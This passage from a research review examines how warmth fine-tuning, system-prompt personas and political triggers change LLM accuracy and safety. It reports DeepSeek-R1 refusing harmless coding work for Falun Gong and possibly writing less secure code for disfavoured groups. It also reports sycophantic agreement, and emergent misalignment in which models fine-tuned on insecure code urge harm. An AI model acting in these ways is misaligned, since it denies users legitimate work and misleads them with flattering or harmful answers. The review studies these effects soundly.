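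For Qwen-32B, F is probably close to zero. If it weren't, the benefit of the cold style would have had to cancel the damage from fine-tuning almost exactly in all 18 conditions. General damage also wouldn't explain why the warm Qwen-32B did so much worse when the user was sad. There is no placebo for Llama-8B or for Mistral-Small, which had the largest loss on plain questions.

### A critique that blames the data

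Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and used three models with about eight billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original responses and another on warm rewrites. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points, on the three tests most similar to those in the first study.

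| Model | TriviaQA, original responses | TriviaQA, warm | TruthfulQA, original responses | TruthfulQA, warm | MedQA, original responses | MedQA, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 | −9 | −9 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | −14 | −5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | −9 |
| Average | −7.0 | −6.7 | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the original responses hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the models were trained on long, rambling conversations but tested on short, single questions. They write in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause", but in their discussion they more cautiously attribute the losses to both the data and the tone.

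The result shows that a warmth study needs this control, but it doesn't overturn the first study's finding. Shi and colleagues trained on about five times as much text as the first study, counting repeated passes, and at twice the learning rate. Heavier training could do general damage that hides a smaller effect of warmth. The cold models in the first study show little sign of such damage.

The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and marked TriviaQA answers by exact match. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The original responses came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o wrote the warm ones, so the two training sets differ in more than tone. A neutral rewrite by GPT-4o would be a better control than the one either team used.

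The critique also doesn't settle whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. Its sycophancy test uses questions of opinion about philosophy, politics and language research, so it doesn't measure factual errors. Before any training, the three models already agreed with the user at least 93% of the time, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly.

Shi and colleagues then trained the models on warm responses to 4,803 prompts, most of them similar to the test questions. Accuracy on GSM8K, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA never fell by more than four points. So training for warmth need not cause a large loss of accuracy, although practice on similar questions could have offset some of the harm.

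On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the same warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Models trained to use a direct, firm, professional or warm tone depending on the subject scored higher than the warm ones in all three cases. This fits the idea that warmth does the most harm when a good answer requires disagreement. The earlier experiment supports this idea less well, because its models trained on the original responses were even less honest than the warm ones.

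### Asking for warmth in the system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the original models a system prompt with nearly the same instructions GPT-4o had followed when writing the warm data. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. The preprint gives figures for two of the models. Qwen-32B became less accurate in all 18 conditions, losing 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B became more accurate in 15 of the 18, gaining 4.4 points on plain questions. Its largest loss was 3.7 points, when the user was both sad and mistaken.

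The instructions were almost the same, so a style may not reduce accuracy as much in a prompt as it does in training. Shi and colleagues gave the same warm prompt to two other models and found that its effect also depends heavily on the model. The scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, minimal prompt | GPT-4o-mini, warm prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, minimal prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, warm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
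| GSM8K | 91.5 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 64.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.2 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 82.0 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| MedQA | 75.6 | 73.2 | 55.0 | 42.6 |

Warmth probably didn't cause Llama's 26-point gain in arithmetic. The minimal prompt, unlike the warm one, told the models to answer "directly and concisely", which may have stopped Llama from writing out its working. In the first study, the same model scored 77% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step. GPT-4o-mini's loss on TriviaQA is also uncertain, because exact matching can reject a correct answer given in a chatty sentence. Llama's losses on the two multiple-choice tests, 16 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on MedQA, are harder to dismiss.

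A third prompt put accuracy first and asked for warmth only where appropriate. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored at least as well on TruthfulQA and MedQA as it did with the minimal prompt, and 3 points lower on GSM8K. But its empathy score on a set of counseling questions rose only from 3.7 to 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the fully warm prompt. The third prompt may have protected accuracy mostly by producing less warmth than the fully warm one.

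### Teaching a model to disagree warmly

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' responses. In June 2026, Cheung and Yang tried something similar for safety. They asked whether the harm comes from warmth or from training data in which the friendly speaker nearly always goes along with the user.

They took conversations from the same public source and prepared three versions. The first had warm responses, as in the first study. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and skeptical and left the responses unchanged. The third combined blunt user messages with warm, calming responses. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered.

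| Model | Before training | Warm responses | Blunt users, original responses | Blunt users, warm and calming responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |

Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth training weakens safety and that better data prevents this. Their table supports the first claim only for SmolLM3 and Qwen, since ordinary warmth training made the other two models safer. The combined version did better than ordinary warm data on all four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Llama after correction for multiple comparisons.

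The blunt users may not fully explain the result, because GPT-4o's instructions for writing the calming responses also included refusing harmful requests when needed and avoiding sycophantic agreement. The models were therefore trained directly on some of the desired behavior. Making only the users blunt also produced safer models than ordinary warmth training did, but with little or no gain in warmth. As in the first study, no model was trained on the unmodified conversations, so the effect of fine-tuning alone is unknown.

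Cheung and Yang's method still reduced accuracy. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points across the four models, which is unlikely to be noise. They report no MMLU scores for ordinary warmth training and did not test whether their models correct a user's false beliefs. Their data may make a warm model better at refusing, but its effect on the factual errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found remains untested.

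## Political triggers and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the American security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, tested whether a system prompt can make a model's code less secure by mentioning whom the code is for. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt named groups or places that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The study gives good evidence that mentioning such groups or places makes the model refuse harmless work. Its published evidence on insecure code is much weaker, and the cause is unknown.

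### One sentence in 121 versions

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as web development and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the researchers added a context, a place or group, or both. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The additions were all irrelevant to the task.

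The published list has 12 contexts, nine places or groups, and 13 named organizations, with "none" counted as one of the contexts and one of the places or groups. Pairing every context with every place or group gives 108 versions, and the organizations bring the total to the 121 that CrowdStrike reports. The researchers sent each of the 50 tasks five times under each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

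The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter model from its downloadable weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could have affected the results. A second AI model then rated the security of each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a similar rate, 16%, for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt said the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet", R1's rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

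R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied that it couldn't help. The model could evidently do the task, so this is over-refusal rather than lost ability.

### How far 27.2% is from chance

Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250, the standard error of the difference is

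√( 0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250 ) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points. The rise is about 2.2 standard errors, which would pass the usual threshold of 1.96 if CrowdStrike had tested only this version.

But it tested 120 versions against the baseline. At the usual threshold, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about six would look significant even if none of the additions had any effect, and about three of those would show worse code. Publishing the most striking one would make a chance result look like a real effect, which is known as the multiple comparisons problem.

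The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.04% for each, or a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. The Tibet version would have needed a rate of roughly 33% to pass. Even if CrowdStrike knew the baseline perfectly, the observed rise would be only 2.9 standard errors. Bonferroni is a strict test, and failing it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The correction would also be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out this version before seeing the results, but they don't report doing so.

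Some of the rise may be unrelated to Tibet. The Washington Post described the research two months earlier, and an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* includes a rate for industrial control systems with no group named.

| Addition to the prompt | Vulnerable responses (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8 |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2 |
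| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1 |

Both accounts give the same 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong, so the figures probably come from the same test. If they do, "based in Tibet" added 4.4 points, about 1.1 standard errors, and the industrial control system added the other 3.8 points of the headline rise.

The Islamic State result is stronger. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, and CrowdStrike probably excluded those refusals when calculating the 42.1% rate, because no whole number of responses out of 250 gives that percentage. That would leave about 98 responses, and the rise over the plain industrial control prompt would be about 3.4 standard errors. But the requests that R1 answered may be an unusual mix of tasks.

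### Repeated tasks and pooled versions

These calculations treat the 250 responses as independent, but they are five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If a model makes a mistake on a task once, it will probably make it again. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, N responses carry about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With five attempts and a correlation of 0.5, 250 responses are worth only 83, and the Tibet rise shrinks from 2.2 standard errors to 1.3.

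On the other hand, R1 attempted the same 50 tasks with and without the Tibet wording, so a paired comparison would probably be more precise. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI-written code, measures the effect of context in this way, one task at a time. Applied to CrowdStrike's test, the effect on task t would be

Δ(t) = share vulnerable with the trigger − share vulnerable without it,

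and the standard error of the average would be the standard deviation of these 50 differences divided by √50. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the Tibet result would be 2.9 standard errors from zero. If it were 35 points, the result would be 1.7. CrowdStrike doesn't report the differences, so the right figure could be on either side of 2.2.

Pooling the versions would give much firmer evidence. "Based in Tibet" appears with all 12 contexts, so its 3,000 responses could be compared with 3,000 for the same contexts with no place named. Ignoring the clustering, the standard error falls to about one point. With only eight places or groups to compare, the Bonferroni threshold drops to 2.7 standard errors, so a difference of about three points would be enough. Pooling would also separate the effect of Tibet from that of the industrial control system. But it wouldn't add any new tasks,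 so a result that depended on a handful of the 50 might not hold for programming in general.

CrowdStrike may have done something like this. It says that several additions had statistically significant effects and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. But it doesn't give the rates behind that statement, the statistical test, or any correction for the number of comparisons.

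Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst examples. He notes that it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems, and assumes they were less bad. The Post's description supports him, since it says software for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong was only "somewhat more apt" to be poor. CrowdStrike also sells security products, and its report ends with an invitation to try them. This commercial interest is another reason to want all 121 rates, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

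Those rates would also show the effect of politically neutral additions, which matters because harmless changes in wording can shift a model's scores too. The design already includes good comparisons, such as "based in the USA" and the named companies. Tom's Hardware reports in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* that the code for American clients was the most secure, but it gives no figure.

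CrowdStrike's other evidence has similar gaps. A smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's responses, often showed "even more extreme biases", but the report includes no numbers for it. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly gave R1 a prompt with several triggers that asked for a website for a Uyghur group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. When they requested a site for a football fan club instead, the flaws were milder, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites it generated or how closely the two requests matched.

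### Errors by the AI judge

All of these rates depend on the AI judge. To check it, one person rated 85 randomly chosen responses. The judge was right about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of cases, with an F1 score of 0.89. (In this setting, F1 combines the share of the judge's warnings that were correct with the share of vulnerable code that it caught.)

Errors of this kind don't necessarily exaggerate the effect. Suppose the judge flags a share s of vulnerable responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, whatever the prompt. Then

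measured difference = (s − f) × true difference.

If s is 90% and f is 10%, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 8. Error rates that are the same under every prompt therefore make the effect look smaller.

The judge may make more errors under some prompts than others. For example, a program for a Uyghur group may contain the group's name, which may lead the judge to rate it more harshly. Starting from the same values of s and f, an increase in the judge's false alarms from 10% to 19% of safe responses would produce the whole rise from 19% to 27.2%. The human check couldn't have revealed this, because 85 ratings spread over 121 versions is less than one per version. It would help to remove the names from the code before the judge rates it.

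The check may also have used an unrepresentative sample. An accuracy of 91% on 85 responses means that the judge and the person disagreed on eight. An F1 of 0.89 then implies that the person found between 31 and 42 of the responses vulnerable. That is at least 36%, well above the 19% to 27% that CrowdStrike reports for R1. The sample may have included weaker models, which would make the judge's accuracy on R1's code less certain.

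The measured rate of harmful behavior can depend heavily on the choice of judge. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of model responses using different judges and cut-off rules, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Building and attacking a program is a better way to judge its security than asking a model's opinion. *A.S.E 2.0* builds each program, runs tests on it and then attacks it with a known exploit. A program can fail to build, fail the tests, work but be exploitable, or work and resist the attack. The method can miss other vulnerabilities, but it separates insecure code from code that doesn't work. CrowdStrike's main example has both problems. R1's payment program for a financial institution in Tibet had secret values written directly into the code, which is a security flaw, and it also wasn't valid PHP. If triggers make R1's programs worse in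 every respect, they reduce its general programming ability, and weaker security is only part of that.

### The proposed cause: emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause. It thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek-R1 was deliberately trained to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behavior on unrelated subjects.

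Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes called for the eradication of humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that the effect came from the apparent intention behind the code and not from the flaws themselves.

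*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activity corresponding to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the damage from insecure code.

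A model can start to behave badly and remain about as capable as before. Gupta and colleagues note that some standard capability scores did not fall much in Betley and colleagues' tests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked this more widely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by training eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this bad behavior. Average accuracy on science questions, GSM8K and an instruction-following test stayed within 1.7 points of the original for six of the models, but fell 6.7 points for Ministral-3-14B and 5.9 for Gemma-3-4B. All eight also gave more incoherent answers, by as much as 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B, and the accuracy tests mostly didn't reflect this.

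The effect is also less dependable than the early results suggested. On average, training those eight models on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to eight of Betley and colleagues' original questions, though it did increase discriminatory answers on a separate test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code misaligns only the versions specialized for programming. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and judged about 5% of its coherent answers misaligned. A low rate of misalignment may therefore result from any unusual training.

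### Why the experiment can't identify the cause

CrowdStrike's explanation is that training R1 to follow the party's values taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association spread to its code. Political training of some kind is plausible, since Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". But Betley and colleagues' experiment is only a loose parallel, because insecure code was its training data rather than the result. Their models also misbehaved on ordinary questions, while R1's code was normal until a trigger appeared. Domingues and colleagues cite work on models that are a closer match, since they pass standard tests and misbehave only in certain contexts.

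The main difficulty is that CrowdStrike tested only the finished model. Showing that political training caused the effect would require comparing R1 with a copy that differed only in lacking that training. Without that comparison, several other explanations fit the results equally well.

R1 could have learned the associations from ordinary text in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Text that describes a group as dangerous might have a similar influence, even without political training. The Islamic State result fits this explanation well, because most writing about that group is hostile, whatever country it comes from, and R1's code for it was the worst in the published figures.

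The Post's report suggests the training data may have contained poorer code from places such as Tibet. It also mentions deliberate sabotage on government orders, for which there is no direct evidence. A Slashdot commenter offers a more mundane explanation, that any irrelevant detail distracts a reasoning model. R1 did spend some of its reasoning on whether to help Falun Gong. Prompts naming an equally irrelevant but uncontroversial group, such as the commenter's example of the Monty Python film crew, would test that explanation.

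Research on censorship doesn't settle the matter either. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the training text, later fine-tuning and filters applied afterwards as possible sources of DeepSeek's censorship. Running the raw weights rules out only the filters. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored far fewer of 10,030 political prompts than R1 did. This is weak evidence that R1's later training added censorship, because the researchers had selected those prompts for being censored by R1, so almost any other model would have censored fewer.

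The smaller Llama-based model began as a Western model and was then trained on R1's responses. If it writes worse code for Uyghurs and the original Llama does not, it must have acquired the tendency from those responses. That would show a model can acquire the effect without DeepSeek's pretraining data, though not how R1 itself acquired it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

CrowdStrike suggests that newer Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, could have similar biases, but no one appears to have published a replication on them. The closest evidence comes from two teams that gave R1 more safety training, including on political subjects, and measured the effect on its other abilities. Both teams called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

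Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. Baptista reported for Reuters that, according to Huawei, the model was nearly 100% successful at blocking harmful and politically sensitive content, but only 40% successful when users disguised their requests. Huawei put the loss of performance at less than 1%. The developers' page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("framework"), describes supervised safety training followed by reinforcement learning and states that the model keeps its reasoning performance, but gives no scores. The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, an article drafted with AI, lists the tests as MMLU, GSM8K and the Chinese benchmark C-Eval. The first two are easy for a model as strong as R1, and none of the three tests programming.

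The other version came from the telecommunications company China Unicom and has more detailed results. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned R1 and six smaller DeepSeek models on about 50,000 examples, which mixed safety data with long reasoning to protect the models' abilities. R1's largest gain in recognizing risky content was 72 points, in the category "inciting separatism".

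R1's GPQA score fell by 1.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The smaller models' MATH500 results ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. But LiveCodeBench scores fell for all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, seven falls would occur once in 128 tries. The models shared training data and test questions, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. RealSafe-R1's safety training also lowered the LiveCodeBench scores of all five models in that study, which makes a small loss in programming more believable.

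LiveCodeBench checks whether programs work, not whether they are secure, so neither team's results confirm or refute CrowdStrike's. Researchers could use the teams' models in a better experiment by running the same coding tasks, with and without the triggers, on R1 and on either version of R1-Safe. If political training makes code for Tibet or the Uyghurs less secure, more of that training should widen the security gap between code written with the triggers and code written without them. The experiment would also need a control, a third copy of R1 trained to the same extent on material without political content.

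## Personas and behavioural instructions in system prompts

CrowdStrike's additions to the system prompt described the customer, but developers more often use it to give the model a persona, such as "You are a mathematician", or instructions on how to behave, such as to voice its doubts. Both can change accuracy on questions they were not written for. However, much of the measured loss in accuracy comes from adding text of any kind, and some prompts improve answers.

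### 162 roles and no general gain

Guides to writing prompts often recommend giving the model a role that matches the question. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested that advice with 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or friend. They gave open models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions under each role and with no role.

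None of the 162 roles improved accuracy significantly compared with using no role. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered accuracy. No role made a significant difference to the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, gave accuracy about 0.4 points higher than roles from other fields.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy considerably. This is weaker evidence for personas than it sounds, because chance could produce the same result. If roles had no real effect, but each change of wording had a 5% chance of correcting a wrong answer, at least one of 162 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. A fairer test is to choose the role before seeing the answer. The researchers trained classifiers to do this, and most of their selection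 methods barely beat picking a role at random.

### Expert personas and the Safety Monitor

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clear loss of accuracy. They had an AI model write 12 personas. Eight were experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, and the other four described ways of behaving: critic, safety monitor, helpful and compliant. Each persona came in three lengths, from a label of about five tokens to a description of about 150.

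On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. On a test of this size, the standard error of each difference is under 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the losses.

Hu and colleagues tested six models, but these figures closely match the results for just one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. Their separate scores for five models vary much more. (The two DeepSeek models are the 7B and 8B reasoning models from the safety-training experiments. Mistral has no default system prompt.)

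| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of all 12 personas | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The loss with a matching expert ranges from 1.4 points for Mistral to 22.1 for Llama. Hu and colleagues write that personas lowered accuracy in all four of MMLU's subject groups, but Qwen's scores with the matching expert are, oddly, identical to its default scores in science (68.3%) and the humanities (63.6%). All of its loss came from social science and miscellaneous subjects, where the "expert" was only a generic helpful assistant.

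Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so lost knowledge can't be the whole cause.

The researchers also had another model score open-ended conversations from 1 to 10. They conclude that personas damage coding and improve tasks such as extracting information from a text, but each category has only ten questions. Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, with reported error margins of 0.58 and 1.0 respectively, so the drop may well be noise.

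The evidence for an effect on refusals is better. With the long "Safety Monitor" persona, the model refused 56 of the 79 JailbreakBench attack prompts (70.9%), up from 42 (53.2%), a rise of about 2.3 standard errors. The score counts every refusal as a success, so a persona that made the model refuse everything would get the best possible result.

The 68.0% on MMLU and the 70.9% on JailbreakBench come from different personas, so they don't show that a single instruction made the model safer but less accurate.

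*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found less harm from expert personas in tests of nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The models included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. The personas were shorter, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored answers extracted from text that the models wrote, whereas Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D.

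### Why the comparison needs a placebo prompt

A persona adds words to a prompt as well as meaning, and even meaningless words can lower accuracy. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found this in *Prompt PerturbAItions* when they added one random word, such as "banana" or "quantum", to the end of a question. They used 900 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Easy, a test of elementary science. The models had to answer in one token in the main experiment and could answer freely in a second version. The table converts the results to percentage points.

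| Model | Change with a random word, one-token answers | Change with a random word, free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −8.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −6.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.4 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.6 | −0.8 |

When the models gave one-token answers, accuracy fell in all seven, and the drop was statistically significant in all but Llama-3.2-1B. Random words lowered accuracy more than mild insults did in six of the seven, so rudeness can't fully explain the drop. When the models could answer freely, only the drops for Gemini and Qwen2.5-7B remained significant.

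Shimgekar and colleagues changed the question rather than the system prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a similar test with personas irrelevant to the task, such as "Your name is Alexander" or "Your favorite color is green". The worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points.

The multiple comparisons problem arises here too, because the researchers compared the worst of twelve names or six colors with no persona. By chance alone, the worst of six colors would look significantly harmful in roughly 14% of tasks. Colors had a significant effect in 14% of tasks for the least affected model and in 59% for the most affected, which is far too many to be chance. A regression over all the models and tasks also showed a significant average loss from irrelevant personas.

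These results make a placebo prompt necessary. A developer who adds a safety instruction and sees accuracy fall by three points might have seen the same fall after adding a sentence about a favorite color. The effect of the instruction's content is

accuracy with the instruction − accuracy with the placebo,

where the placebo has a similar length, position and style but doesn't ask for the behavior under test.

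Hu and colleagues' table allows a rough version of this calculation, with the average over all 12 personas as the placebo. Averaged over the five models, the matching expert lowers MMLU accuracy by 9.4 points compared with the default prompt, but by only 0.1 points compared with the average persona. For Qwen, the expert scores 2.1 points higher than the average persona. So on average, nearly all of the loss comes from having a persona rather than from the expertise. The placebo is imperfect because the 12 personas include the matching expert and most of them also give instructions about how to answer.

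In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with a control of 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant", using seven models and five datasets. A single control sentence would not be enough, since its particular wording could affect the results. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases in every case, so the role itself seems to matter, beyond ordinary sensitivity to wording, though more variation can mean better answers as well as worse ones.

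### An instruction to doubt

The content of an instruction can matter a great deal. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) first labeled 15,282 responses from 15 models by the reasoning habits they showed. Correct answers were much more common when a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning, and somewhat less common when it expressed doubt. These are only correlations, since a model may express doubt when a problem is hard.

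The researchers then wrote two prompts for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. One required it to express doubt at every step and add caveats even when it was fairly confident. The other asked it to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the relevant field of knowledge and notice missing information. The scores are percentages, with 95% confidence intervals for the changes in parentheses.

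| Test | Questions | No behavioral prompt | Doubt at every step | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.8 | 80.2 (−9.0 to −0.2) | 90.6 (+2.6 to +9.0) |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 550 | 58.4 | 46.3 (−16.4 to −7.7) | 62.0 (+0.5 to +6.7) |
| GPQA | 448 | 49.1 | 45.6 (−8.3 to +0.9) | 49.8 (−3.8 to +5.1) |

The prompt that called for doubt lowered accuracy by 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro Math and 4.6 on MATH500, while the other prompt raised accuracy on both. Neither prompt had a clear effect on GPQA. The model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, so its accuracy had room to fall, although the researchers describe it as near chance.

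Nyandwi and colleagues' two prompts partly serve as controls for each other, though the study had no placebo prompt. Both add instructions about how to reason, but one raised accuracy and the other lowered it, so added text alone can't explain the loss. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro Math differed by 15.7 points between the two. Each prompt changes several of the model's habits at once, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

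This result shouldn't discourage developers from asking a model to be honest about uncertainty. The harmful prompt required doubt whether or not the model had a reason for it. The helpful prompt also addressed uncertainty, but it told the model to express confidence when the reasoning was strong.

### Prompts that improve the answers

The calibrated-confidence prompt is a simple example of prompt optimization, in which a developer uses measurements to design or choose a better prompt. Its gain of 5.8 points on MATH500 is larger than many of the losses attributed to system prompts. But the researchers found the useful habits partly by studying answers to MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, the two benchmarks on which the prompt then helped, so gains on benchmarks they hadn't studied would be more convincing.

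Tailoring personas to individual questions also helps a little. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a model write a persona for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization for a question about ancient Crete. The more specialized personas gave significant average gains over no persona, but using one fixed expert per subject did not. The method is less useful at scale because another model has to process each question first. The narrowest expert personas also significantly lowered the accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model in 22% of tasks.

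Ordinary default prompts can raise accuracy too. In Hu and colleagues' results, Llama scored 68.4% on MMLU with its default system prompt, which the researchers describe as focused on safety, and 64.0% with an empty one. The other three models with default prompts also scored higher with them, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Perhaps a model works best with the kind of prompt used in its training. If so, some of the loss attributed to a persona comes from removing the default prompt.

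Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, suggest why familiar prompts might help. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, and a model can learn accidental links between the form of a question and the kind of answer to give. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrongly answered "no" to "Does 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never did so when the question was just "2+5=7?" In one such wrong reply, the model rejected a correct sum and then gave the same sum as the right answer, so it could still do the arithmetic.

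Murray and colleagues built an automated search for such failures, which also include unnecessary refusals and unrequested code. When they repeated the search with Anthropic's published system prompts in place, the failures were much rarer and harder to reproduce, although some remained. These prompts describe in detail how Claude should behave, which may directly discourage the mistakes.

However, the extra text alone may account for part of the improvement. The same researchers found that the open model Tülu 3 sometimes denied true facts, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod, because its training data contained similar questions about false inventions. Placing unrelated conversations before the question made these denials less common. Even examples of the model rejecting false claims reduced them. A placebo prompt can therefore raise accuracy as well as lower it, so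 developers need to test one before crediting their own prompt with an improvement.

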